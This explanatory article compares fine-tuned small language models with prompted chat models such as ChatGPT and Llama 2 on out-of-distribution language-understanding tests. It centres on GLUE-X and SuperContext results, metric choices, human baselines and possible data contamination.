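# How fine-tuned small language models and large chat models compare when language-understanding test data shift

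## What is being compared, and what counts as a shift in the data

Natural language understanding is the part of natural language processing in which a program makes a judgement about a text, such as whether a review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these programs now start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned the general patterns of a language from a large body of unlabelled text. A developer can fine-tune a fairly small model, which means training it further on labelled examples of a single task so that it becomes a classifier. The developer can instead prompt a large chat model such as ChatGPT, describing the task in words and taking the reply as the answer.

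Either method can work well on texts that resemble the developer's own examples, but in use, texts often come from other sources. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews makes more errors on reviews of kitchen appliances. Researchers call the difference between the two sets of texts a distribution shift, and their early experiments gave conflicting results about which kind of model loses less accuracy when the data shifts.

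In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) warned that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn coincidental patterns in that dataset and generalise poorly outside it. They listed "potential for robustness" among the advantages of giving a model only instructions. Earlier studies supported the warning about fine-tuning, but the advantage for prompting was still a conjecture.

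### Fine-tuning and prompting

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set the pattern for fine-tuning with *BERT*, an encoder that converts a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. Each vector also depends on the words to the left and right. For pretraining, they picked 15% of the word pieces at random, masked most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals. The pretraining text had no task labels and consisted of 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia.

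A BERT classifier puts a special marker at the front of every input and uses the vector at that position as a summary of the whole text. A classification head, a new matrix of weights with one row per label, multiplies this vector to give each label a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning on labelled examples then adjusts every weight in the network, including the head, to put more probability on the correct labels. In the smaller BERT the summary vector has 768 numbers, so a task with three labels adds only 2,304 weights to the roughly 110 million from pretraining. The finished model performs one task and can return only that task's labels.

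Some small models in this literature, such as T5 and BART, are encoder-decoders, in which an encoder processes the input and a second network, the decoder, writes an output word by word. T5 gives even a classification as text. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the target for a well-formed sentence is the word "acceptable". In *GLUE-X* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large (738 million parameters) and BART-large (406 million) alongside encoders such as RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They also included GPT-2, which has only a decoder. "Fine-tuned small model" covers all of these models, which have fewer than about a billion parameters and are trained further on labelled examples of one task.

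A chat model needs no such training. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes ChatGPT as a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, partly with human feedback on its replies. The user writes something like "Is this review positive or negative?", adds the review, and reads the label from the response. A prompt that contains only instructions is called zero-shot. If the user also includes a few solved examples, the method is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as its input window would hold, whereas fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands. The examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, and they affect only its response to that prompt.

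Free-form replies put generative models at a small disadvantage. Wang, Hu and colleagues had to process some outputs by hand, and they noted that classification may disfavour these models because their replies aren't restricted to the permitted labels.

### The GLUE tasks and their scores

Many of the experiments draw on GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English datasets, eight of which are relevant here. The examples below are real items from the T5 paper, mostly shortened.

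| Task | Question | Example | Correct answer | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "it confirms fincher's status as a film maker…" | positive | 67,000 | accuracy |
| CoLA | Is this an acceptable English sentence? | "John made Bill master of himself." | acceptable | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | Two reports of one remark by Donald Rumsfeld about seeing old evidence in a new light | equivalent | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 |
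| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | One about being desirable in ancient Rome, one about getting a job at an IT company | not duplicate | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | A firm's representatives were out of reach on Wednesday; they were out of reach on Thursday for comment on a lawsuit | 3.25 (maximum 5) | 7,000 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
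| MNLI | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | Premise: a speaker recalls the St. Louis Cardinals as mostly a losing team. Hypothesis: they have always won | contradiction | 393,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to the question? | "Where did Jebe die?", with a sentence placing his death on the road to Samarkand | entailment (it does) | 105,000 | accuracy |
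| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | First: some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians. Second: Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants | not entailment | 2,500 | accuracy |

MNLI, QNLI and RTE are all natural language inference tasks, but their data differ in origin, labels and size. MNLI has three labels and premises from ten kinds of source, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. QNLI is a question-answering dataset that Wang, Singh and colleagues converted into sentence pairs. RTE merges four small datasets, combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, and has less than a hundredth of MNLI's training data. The Slovenian example also illustrates a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task generally. Almost every word of the second text occurs in the first, so a classifier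 that relied on word overlap would wrongly answer "entailment".

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one label dominates. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are equivalent, so a program that always answers "equivalent" scores 68%. F1 combines precision (how many of the pairs marked equivalent really are) with recall (how many of the equivalent pairs the program found). It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is a weaker safeguard than people often assume, because the program that always answers "equivalent" gets an F1 of 81 on MRPC. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, and the same program scores only about 40 on it.

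The Matthews correlation counts the true negatives (TN) too:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing gives 0. Benchmarks usually multiply it by 100 and average it with accuracies, even though guessing between two balanced labels gives 50% accuracy.

### What can shift

Write x for a text and y for its label. The training examples are draws from a distribution P(x, y), and the test examples are draws from a distribution Q(x, y). If Q equals P, the test is in-distribution (ID); in practice this means a held-out part of the same dataset. If Q differs from P while the task and the set of labels stay the same, the test is out-of-distribution (OOD). The joint distribution factors in two ways:

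P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, uses these factors to separate the kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of texts changes from P(x) to Q(x), but any given text keeps the same label. Moving from film reviews to appliance reviews is roughly a covariate shift.

In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels change from P(y) to Q(y), while the texts within each class look the same as before. Wang, Singh and colleagues observed such a change within GLUE, between the training and test data of QQP. A label shift alone can change a classifier's accuracy. For example, a hypothetical classifier that is right on 95% of non-duplicate pairs and 80% of duplicate pairs has an accuracy of about 89.5% if 63% of the pairs are non-duplicates, and 87.5% if half of them are.

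In a concept shift, the rule that links texts to labels changes, so Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). Michel often attributes this to annotators following slightly different conventions. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The paper calls this case "label shift", a term that other papers use differently. A model cannot learn from software reviews alone that the phrase is praise when it describes mascara. Hupkes and colleagues point out that adding the domain to the input can remove the conflict, which is easy to do in a prompt.

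Real OOD tests seldom isolate one of these. CoLA's sentences come from linguistics books and articles, while Yang and colleagues built an OOD test for it from high-school English exams. One of the test's unacceptable items is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." Each half is grammatical, but the answer contradicts itself, so the standard of acceptability has changed as well as the source of the texts.

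The shifts described so far are natural ones, in which people produced the texts for some ordinary purpose and a researcher gathered them. Adversarial test sets are different, because their makers look for inputs on which models fail. AdvGLUE adds typos and distracting sentences to GLUE items, and ANLI consists of inference problems written over several rounds to defeat the models of the day. Results on such sets are a poor guide to how much accuracy models lose when the source of the text changes in an ordinary way. On MNLI, the larger BERT's accuracy fell only from 86.7% on genres in the training data to 85.9% on the "mismatched" test section, which uses other genres. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, concluded from about 14,000 natural shifts that challenge sets overstate the problem. The boundary between natural and adversarial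 tests is not always clear, however. One of the OOD tests that Yang and colleagues use for RTE is HANS, which was designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues.

### Point drop and relative drop

The simplest measure of the loss is the point drop, the ID score minus the OOD score. The relative drop divides that difference by the ID score. Suppose model A scores 90 ID and 75 OOD, and model B scores 70 and 57. B has the smaller point drop (13 points against 15), but A has the smaller relative drop (16.7% against 18.6%). Whichever measure is used, A is the better choice for classifying the OOD texts because it gets more of them right.

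Point drops and relative drops can rank the same models differently. In the GLUE-X averages, T5-small falls from 80.35 to 65.43 and T5-base from 85.92 to 70.05, so T5-small loses fewer points (14.92 against 15.87) but a slightly larger share of its score (18.57% against 18.47%). Yang and colleagues use both measures in their paper, reporting relative drops for the fine-tuned models but point drops for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's drop of 11.49 points is a relative drop of 14.7%.

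The relative drop also depends on where a metric has its zero. With two balanced labels and equal error rates on both, the Matthews correlation is twice the accuracy minus one. If accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, a relative drop of 19%, the Matthews correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a relative drop of 50%. This is partly why CoLA, which is scored by Matthews correlation, tends to show a much larger relative drop than the other tasks.

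Calderon and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the OOD texts may be harder. Suppose a model trained on source A scores 90 on A and 75 on source B. If the same model trained on B would score only 80 on B, then 10 of the 15 points lost reflect the difficulty of B and only 5 reflect the change of source. In their experiments with fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty explained an average of 83% of the variation in point drops on inference, but only 34% on sentiment. Separating the two effects requires labelled training data from the OOD source, which most benchmarks lack. Other researchers predict a model's OOD score from its ID score and call any surplus over that prediction effective robustness.

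### Known and unknown training data

For a fine-tuned model, OOD has a definite meaning because the developer chose the labelled training set. A test set from another source is OOD relative to it. Pretraining complicates this a little. For example, BERT's pretraining text included English Wikipedia, which is also the source of QNLI's sentences. But the pretraining text had no task labels, and Devlin and colleagues disclosed what it was.

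The examples in the prompt are the only task data that an outside researcher can be sure a chat model has seen. Calderon and colleagues therefore define a shift for prompted models as a difference in source between those examples and the test text. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so this definition doesn't apply, and a gap between the model's scores on an "ID" and an "OOD" test set may only mean that one set is harder. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers claim to test generalisation without checking how the test data relate to the training data. They found that such cases had become more common in the papers they reviewed, and attributed this mainly to the growth of huge training corpora, many of which outsiders can't inspect.

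Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled definition of OOD for models whose pretraining data are undisclosed. Wang, Hu and colleagues chose not to test ChatGPT on GLUE or GLUE-X because its training data might contain all of GLUE, a form of contamination, and used datasets released in 2022 instead. When a results table lists ELECTRA and ChatGPT under the same "OOD" heading, the label means that the test set is out of distribution relative to ELECTRA's training examples, which may not be true for ChatGPT's.

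## GLUE-X: how much fine-tuned models lose on eight tasks

Apart from MNLI's mismatched section, GLUE's test examples come from the same datasets as its training examples, so GLUE scores are almost all ID scores. Yang and colleagues built GLUE-X to test the same models on other texts. They kept GLUE's training data and metrics for the eight tasks and added OOD test sets with matching labels. For example, a model trained on SST-2's sentences from film reviews must also classify reviews of restaurants and household goods, with no further training.

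| Training data | OOD test sets (number of items) | Change of source |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Amazon (4 million), Yelp (598,000), Flipkart (205,041), IMDB (50,000) | Sentences from film reviews to whole reviews of films, businesses and products |
| CoLA | Grammar Test (304,277) | Linguistics publications to school English exams |
| MRPC | QQP (404,276), Twitter (16,777) | News to Quora questions and tweets |
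| QQP | MRPC (4,076), Twitter (16,777) | Quora questions to news and tweets |
| STS-B | SICK (9,840) | Mixed sources to short descriptions of scenes |
| MNLI | MNLI-mismatched (9,832), SNLI (570,152), SICK (9,840) | Some genres to others, and to descriptions of scenes |
| QNLI | NewsQA (119,525) | Wikipedia to news articles |
| RTE | SciTail (26,527), HANS (60,000) | Mostly news to science questions and template sentences |

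The paper reports 15 OOD datasets but lists 14. SICK and Twitter each serve two tasks, so the 14 datasets make 16 pairings of dataset and task. Most of the datasets already existed, and a few needed conversion. Yang and colleagues made the Grammar Test from multiple-choice exam questions by filling each gap with one of the options, and labelled the result acceptable if the option was correct and unacceptable otherwise. They also converted NewsQA to QNLI's format and rounded SICK's similarity ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 4.

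GLUE-X fine-tunes 19 models, from ALBERT-base (12 million parameters) to GPT2-large (774 million). For each model and task, it tries several learning rates and batch sizes, keeps the version with the best ID score, and tests that version on the OOD sets. The ID scores come from GLUE's validation sets. If the same validation examples were used to choose the version, as seems likely, the ID scores are slightly too high and the drops slightly too large. GLUE-X also tests GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 through prompts.

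### The size of the drop

All 19 models score lower OOD than ID on all eight tasks. The relative drop in the average score is 20.05% for the typical model and ranges from 16.33% for ELECTRA-large to 22.88% for the smallest GPT-2. ELECTRA-large also has the highest average on both kinds of test, 89.18 ID and 74.62 OOD. It is an encoder with 334 million parameters, about the size of BERT-large, but it was pretrained to spot words that a smaller network had swapped into a text, rather than to fill in masked words as BERT was.

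| Task | ELECTRA-large, ID | ELECTRA-large, OOD | Point drop | Relative drop | Humans, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.25 | 94.67 | 2.58 | 2.7% | 92.36 |
| STS-B | 88.06 | 81.14 | 6.92 | 7.9% | 80.28 |
| RTE | 88.45 | 78.74 | 9.71 | 11.0% | 86.53 |
| MNLI | 89.29 | 76.94 | 12.35 | 13.8% | 84.13 |
| QQP | 89.84 | 77.24 | 12.60 | 14.0% | 78.46 |
| QNLI | 93.65 | 80.44 | 13.21 | 14.1% | 81.10 |
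| MRPC | 92.60 | 69.96 | 22.64 | 24.4% | 79.31 |
| CoLA | 74.33 | 37.85 | 36.48 | 49.1% | 58.98 |
| Average | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.56 | 16.3% | 80.14 |

CoLA accounts for 31% of the points that ELECTRA-large loses. On the other seven tasks, the model's average falls from 91.3 to 79.9, a relative drop of 12.5%. CoLA also accounts for most of ELECTRA-large's lead over the runner-up, T5-large. That lead is 1.8 points with CoLA and 0.4 without it. ELECTRA-large has the best OOD score on four tasks, T5-large on three (QNLI, RTE and MRPC) and XLNet-large on MNLI.

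### Why some tasks lose more than others

Yang and colleagues argue that the drop grows with the distance between the training texts and the test texts. They measure this distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They take equal numbers of sentences from the two datasets, convert each sentence into a vector with RoBERTa-base, and compare the vectors using a similarity function k. If a and a′ are different sentences from the first dataset, and b and b′ from the second, then

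MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

The result is near zero when sentences resemble those in the other dataset as much as those in their own.

The paper's own distances don't support the argument. CoLA and the Grammar Test are only 0.23 apart, yet this pair has the largest drop. SST-2 is 2.4 from IMDB and at least 1.1 from each of its other test sets, and it has the smallest drop. The rank correlation between each task's average distance and ELECTRA-large's drop is −0.76, so the model tended to lose less on tasks with more distant test texts. Eight tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the data clearly don't show that drops grow with distance.

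A likely reason is that MMD compares texts and ignores labels, so it can detect a covariate shift but not a change in the rule that links texts to labels. People praise films and products with mostly the same words, so the rule from SST-2 still works on product reviews even though the texts look very different.

The Grammar Test's texts resemble the training texts, but the rule for what counts as acceptable has changed, as in the self-contradicting answer about the post office. The share of unacceptable items may have changed too, because multiple-choice questions tend to have more wrong options than right ones. The Matthews correlation then magnifies any drop in performance. The test is also hard for people, whose score of 58.98 is by far their lowest.

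MRPC has few training pairs, and most of them are equivalent. In QQP, one of its two OOD tests, only about 37% of pairs are duplicates, so a model that has learned to expect mostly equivalent pairs will label too many as duplicates. The datasets also define a match differently. MRPC pairs match if they report the same thing about an event, while QQP pairs match if the people asking want to know the same thing. Training on QQP and testing on MRPC and Twitter lowers performance by 12.60 points, little more than half the drop from training on MRPC. QQP's training set, which is about a hundred times larger, may help, but the two drops are also measured on slightly different test sets.

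Some of the averages combine test sets with very different results. MNLI's mismatched section is only 0.037 from the training data, and BERT lost less than a point on it. If ELECTRA-large also scored about 89 there, and the three test sets count equally, its average on SNLI and SICK must be about 71, a drop of 18 points compared with 12 across all three. RTE's OOD score similarly combines SciTail, an ordinary set of science questions, with the shortcut tests in HANS, and the published tables don't separate them.

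### The human baseline

A low OOD score could simply mean the new test is harder, so Yang and colleagues also measured how well people do. A crowdsourcing company recruited annotators who had an undergraduate degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country. The annotators read short instructions and a few examples from the ID dataset, then labelled 1,000 items from each OOD dataset. Two people labelled each item, or ten for SICK, and their average agreement was 0.857. This is closer to in-context learning than to fine-tuning, because the annotators did not study thousands of ID examples first.

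The human average is 80.14, which is 5.5 points above ELECTRA-large. An appendix to the paper lists different human scores for RTE (83.47), MRPC (84.70) and QQP (85.43), which would raise the average over the eight tasks to 81.3, although the appendix still gives it as 80.14. According to a footnote, the human scores for these three tasks were still being adjusted. The 80.14 figure is the better one to use because it is the mean of the human scores in the main results, shown in the table above.

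The adjustments are large enough to affect the comparison. On QQP, the human annotators lead ELECTRA-large by 1.2 points with one set of values and 8.2 with the other. Their 21-point lead on CoLA is more secure and makes up almost half of the total human advantage. ELECTRA-large beats them on SST-2 and STS-B, and T5-large narrowly beats them on QNLI.

Yang and colleagues also compare the human OOD average with a human ID average of 87.10, a relative drop of about 8%, half of ELECTRA-large's. However, they describe collecting human answers only for the OOD datasets, so the two averages may come from different people with different instructions. The human OOD scores are firmer evidence than the drop. They show that the CoLA test is hard for people as well as models, and that the best fine-tuned models scored at least five points below humans on MNLI, RTE and MRPC.

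### Pretraining, size and ID score

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's architecture matters more than its size. Their main evidence is that models of the same family have similar relative drops. The three sizes of T5 drop by 16.98%, 18.47% and 18.57%, and the two sizes of RoBERTa by 18.46% and 19.40%. ELECTRA is an exception, since its large, base and small versions drop by 16.33%, 21.11% and 20.17%, which covers nearly three quarters of the range across all 19 models.

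The OOD scores themselves are better evidence. Five of the models have between 334 and 361 million parameters, and their averages range from 65.03 for GPT2-medium to 74.62 for ELECTRA-large. RoBERTa-base scores 68.73 with 125 million parameters, while GPT2-large scores 66.46 with six times as many. ELECTRA-small, with 13 million, ties with GPT2-medium. But size isn't irrelevant, because in every family with several sizes, the larger model has the higher OOD average.

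"Architecture" is also an imprecise term for the differences between these models. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have nearly the same network design and differ mainly in their pretraining task and the amount of text they were trained on. The 8.8-point gap between BERT-large and ELECTRA-large is therefore better evidence about pretraining than about network design.

T5's results on MRPC's OOD tests may partly reflect contamination. Its three versions take the top three places, and even T5-small (71.63) scores higher than ELECTRA-large (69.96). The T5 paper explains that Google mixed labelled examples from the GLUE tasks, including QQP, into the pretraining of its final T5 models. If Yang and colleagues started from those models, T5 had already been trained on labelled data from QQP, one of the two test sources.

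The ID average predicts the OOD average well. Across the 19 models, their correlation is 0.96, and each additional ID point is associated with about 1.2 additional OOD points. A model's distance from the fitted line is a rough measure of its effective robustness. T5-small is furthest above the line, by 2.6 points, and ELECTRA-base is furthest below, by 1.7. These distances are small compared with the typical loss of 17 points, so the GLUE score was already a good guide to which of these models would do best on GLUE-X.

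ID and OOD scores are less closely related on single tasks. On MRPC, the published scores have a correlation of about +0.6 over the 19 models, although Yang and colleagues write that the correlation is inverse and suggest that a small test set may be the cause. That statement also appears in an earlier version of the paper, which tested MRPC on QQP, RTE and HANS, and may be left over from there. Some pairs of models do rank in opposite order on MRPC's ID and OOD tests. For example, RoBERTa-large scores three points higher than T5-small on the ID test and six points lower on the OOD tests.

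### Training only the head

Fine-tuning changes every weight, so it might damage general knowledge from pretraining that would be useful on new texts. One precaution is linear probing, in which the developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only the classification head. Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that linear probing can beat full fine-tuning on image classification when the shift is large. They proposed combining the two methods by training the head first and then the whole network.

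Yang and colleagues compared all three methods using RoBERTa-base on MNLI. Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on both ID and OOD tests. They argue that this is because language tasks are more complex than image classification, so a head on frozen features cannot learn them adequately. The combined method did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning OOD. These results come from only one model and one task, but they suggest that changing all the weights was worth the risk and that the order of training made only a small difference.

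### Do the models rely on the same words as people?

A model that reaches the right answer for a bad reason might fail when the text comes from a different source. To check for this, Yang and colleagues asked two annotators to mark the words that justify the label in 6,000 reviews from each of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. They then removed words or short phrases and recorded how far the model's score for the correct label fell. Removing "bad" from "This movie was so unbelievably bad" should lower the score much more than removing "movie". The words whose removal lowers the score most are the model's rationale. Precision is the share of these words that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' words that are in the rationale.

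Overlap with human rationales is low on sentiment. ELECTRA-small has the highest F1, 20.54, with a precision of 15% and a recall of 42%, followed by ELECTRA-large at 20.23. RoBERTa-large has the lowest, 11.45, even though it classifies 93% of the OOD reviews correctly and ELECTRA-small only 89%. On inference, where the human rationales come from the e-SNLI dataset, all the models score between 30.9 and 35.0, and RoBERTa-large is second. Agreement with human rationales is therefore a poor guide to which model will stay accurate on new texts. It may also be a poor measure of what a model uses, since a long review often contains several words that support the same verdict, and removing one of them leaves the verdict unchanged.

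### Newer encoders

The GLUE-X models date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers have since released better encoders, such as ModernBERT. GLUE-X does not appear to have been rerun with these newer models, and papers on them usually report ordinary GLUE scores. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), for example, lists a GLUE average of 88.4 for ModernBERT-base, which has 149 million parameters. That is close to ELECTRA-large's 89.18 at less than half the size, though the two averages come from different training procedures. The same paper reports 86.0 for its own encoder of 31 million parameters. If ModernBERT-base fell on the line through the older models' scores, its 88.4 would correspond to about 72 on GLUE-X, but the newer encoders would have to be tested to know whether they follow that line.

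*NeoBERT* (2025) cautions that GLUE's datasets are small and some of their labels are ambiguous, which makes overfitting easy. DeBERTa-v3 leads on GLUE but does comparatively poorly on MTEB, a more recent benchmark of text embeddings. Medicine also offers some direct evidence that newer encoders still lose accuracy when the data source changes. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026), encoders including ModernBERT were trained on one clinical dataset and tested on patients from another. With three classes and no training on the second dataset, accuracy was 40%, compared with 33% for uniform random guessing.

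## ChatGPT and Llama 2 against ELECTRA on the GLUE-X tests

Researchers have also given the GLUE-X tests to chat models, in two experiments by overlapping teams. In both, ELECTRA-large, the best of the fine-tuned models, scored higher than the chat models on most OOD tests. Only one experiment also measured ID scores. In that experiment, the chat models' scores dropped slightly less from ID to OOD tests, but their ID scores were lower.

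### GPT-3.5 with one example per label

In an appendix to GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT, which they call GPT-3.5) and the older text-davinci-003 (which they call GPT-3) on 1,000 items per task. Each prompt contained one solved example per label from the in-distribution dataset, so an MNLI prompt had three examples and an SST-2 prompt had two.

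| Task | GPT-3.5, ID | GPT-3.5, OOD | Point drop | ELECTRA-large, OOD | Point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.75 | 95.92 | −0.17 | 95.14 | 2.11 |
| STS-B | 89.55 | 74.01 | 15.54 | 81.14 | 6.92 |
| RTE | 82.71 | 66.15 | 16.56 | 78.74 | 9.71 |
| MNLI | 72.25 | 66.01 | 6.24 | 76.94 | 12.35 |
| QQP | 75.69 | 67.96 | 7.73 | 77.24 | 12.60 |
| QNLI | 82.78 | 75.84 | 6.94 | 80.44 | 13.21 |
| MRPC | 73.36 | 58.43 | 14.93 | 69.96 | 22.64 |
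| CoLA | 54.99 | 30.77 | 24.22 | 37.85 | 36.48 |
| Average | 78.39 | 66.90 | 11.49 | 74.68 | 14.50 |

GPT-3.5 beats ELECTRA-large only on sentiment, and by less than a point. With 1,000 items, the margin of error on a score near 96% is about 1.2 points, so the two are effectively tied. On the other seven tasks, GPT-3.5 trails by 4.6 points (QNLI) to 12.6 points (RTE). The older text-davinci-003 trails ELECTRA-large on all eight.

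The appendix misprints ELECTRA-large's OOD average as 69.68. The eight scores in the same row average 74.68, so ELECTRA-large leads GPT-3.5 by 7.8 points, not 2.8. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) cites the appendix as evidence that GPT-3.5 fails to outperform ELECTRA-large, which is true with either average. The survey adds that GPT-3.5 is far ahead of GPT-3 on standard tasks and only marginally ahead on OOD ones, but in the appendix the lead is 1.9 points on both.

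The misprint also inflates ELECTRA-large's printed drop to 21.87. That figure is a relative drop, while the drops printed for the GPT models are in points. The table below calculates the drop the same way for every model.

| | ID | OOD | Point drop | Relative drop | Relative drop without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 87.10 | 80.14 | 6.96 | 8.0% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.39 | 66.90 | 11.49 | 14.7% | 11.8% |
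| text-davinci-003 | 76.49 | 64.98 | 11.51 | 15.0% | 12.3% |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.18 | 74.68 | 14.50 | 16.3% | 12.4% |

Yang's (2024) seminar slides, *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners*, rank humans as losing the least performance under a shift, followed by ChatGPT and then fine-tuned models. That ranking holds for the typical fine-tuned model on GLUE-X, which loses 20%. For ELECTRA-large, the ranking depends almost entirely on the CoLA task. Without CoLA, ELECTRA-large and the two GPT models all lose about 12% of their scores.

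ELECTRA-large trained on up to 393,000 labelled examples per task and could have adapted to the peculiarities of each dataset. GPT-3.5 had only a few examples in its prompt, yet it lost nearly as large a share of its score, and it lost more points than ELECTRA-large on RTE and STS-B. One possible reason is that the OOD texts are harder for any model, an objection Calderon and colleagues raised about drops in general. In that case, fine-tuning didn't cause all of ELECTRA-large's drop. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's training data included labelled GLUE items, which would have inflated GPT-3.5's ID scores.

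Yang and colleagues advise caution about the GPT results because of possible contamination and because they didn't consider it entirely fair to compare prompting with fine-tuning.

### Fifteen test sets, one by one

A larger comparison comes from *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which has the same two first authors as GLUE-X. The paper introduces SuperContext, a method that shows a chat model the answer of a fine-tuned small model. To measure the benefit, the team first tested each model alone. They took up to 3,000 items from each OOD dataset and left out SICK as a test for MNLI, which gives 15 pairings of training and test data.

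The chat models were gpt-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The team tested each model with three kinds of prompt. The first was zero-shot, and the second included 16 random examples from the in-distribution (ID) dataset, with results averaged over three draws. The third included the 16 ID examples most similar to each test item, which the team found using BM25, a formula that scores texts by the words they share.

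Over the 15 test sets, ELECTRA-large averages 79.86. ChatGPT averages 66.67 zero-shot, 72.28 with random examples and 71.69 with similar examples chosen by BM25, so choosing similar examples didn't improve on random ones overall. Sentiment has a lot of influence on these averages because four of the 15 test sets belong to SST-2. If each of the eight tasks counts equally, ELECTRA-large scores 75.7, and ChatGPT scores 62.7 zero-shot and 67.5 with 16 examples. The 67.5 is close to the 66.9 in the GLUE-X appendix, where ChatGPT had one example per label.

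| Training data or source of examples | Test data | ELECTRA-large | ChatGPT, zero-shot | ChatGPT, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 94.87 | 93.63 | 94.03 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 96.63 | 96.87 | 97.00 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 95.37 | 94.33 | 94.99 |
| SST-2 | Flipkart | 93.50 | 94.50 | 92.84 |
| CoLA | Grammar Test | 40.29 | 39.05 | 47.15 |
| MRPC | QQP | 54.36 | 69.94 | 66.77 |
| MRPC | Twitter | 72.83 | 50.52 | 55.05 |
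| QQP | MRPC | 79.56 | 42.04 | 79.49 |
| QQP | Twitter | 76.59 | 44.41 | 68.99 |
| MNLI | MNLI-mismatched | 89.13 | 43.85 | 64.77 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 85.47 | 39.23 | 63.70 |
| RTE | HANS | 72.87 | 56.73 | 58.20 |
| RTE | SciTail | 84.02 | 80.38 | 62.54 |
| QNLI | NewsQA | 82.66 | 81.82 | 74.14 |
| STS-B | SICK | 80.74 | 72.61 | 64.60 |

(The paper also gives a 16-example average of 68.34 for RTE. The two RTE scores above average 60.37, and only that figure is consistent with the overall 72.28.)

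ChatGPT's clearest win is on QQP, where zero-shot it leads ELECTRA-large by 15.6 points. ELECTRA-large was fine-tuned on MRPC, where most pairs are equivalent, and this biased it toward a label that is in the minority in QQP. ChatGPT has this advantage only when the developer's labelled data come from a different source than the test data. An ELECTRA-large trained on QQP scores 89.84 on QQP's in-distribution test.

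ChatGPT's other substantial win is on the Grammar Test, where it beats ELECTRA-large by 6.9 points when given 16 examples from CoLA but trails slightly without them. The two models score nearly the same on sentiment. ChatGPT leads by a point on Flipkart and by a fraction of a point on Yelp, while ELECTRA-large leads on Amazon and IMDB. With 3,000 items and scores near 95%, each score has a margin of error of about 0.8 points.

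ChatGPT does worst on inference and paraphrase. Its zero-shot scores are 43.85 on MNLI and 39.23 on SNLI, where guessing uniformly among the three labels gives about 33%. On HANS, which has two equally common labels, it scores 56.73, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On MRPC, it scores 42.04, well below the 68% that comes from always answering "equivalent".

Some of these failures look like problems with the prompt. ChatGPT gets two different scores on Twitter, 50.52 and 44.41, depending on whether the dataset is used as a test for MRPC or QQP. That choice should make no difference in a zero-shot prompt, which includes no examples from either, so the samples or the wording must have differed.

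Solved examples raise the MRPC score by 37 points and the scores on MNLI-mismatched, SNLI and QQP's Twitter test by 21 to 25 points each, but they lower the score on SciTail by 18 points and on NewsQA and SICK by about 8 each. Examples from a different source can evidently help or hurt a chat model's performance on a task, much as training data can for a small model. A developer who had only RTE examples would have gotten better results on SciTail's science questions without using them.

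The table also helps explain ELECTRA-large's 12-point drop on MNLI in GLUE-X, where it averages 76.94 on three OOD tests. In the table, it scores 89.13 on MNLI-mismatched, almost the same as its ID score of 89.29, and 85.47 on SNLI. Its score on SICK, the third test, must therefore have been about 56. Most of the drop came from SICK, which SuperContext's MNLI results leave out.

Llama-2-7B-chat does worse than ChatGPT. It averages 55.92 zero-shot and 58.54 with 16 random examples, compared with 76.84 for ELECTRA-large on the same items. These items differ slightly from the ones given to ChatGPT, so ELECTRA-large's average differs from its average in the ChatGPT comparison. In the paper's breakdown by dataset, Llama's scores seem to be shifted down one row from QQP onwards, so the averages by task are safer to use.

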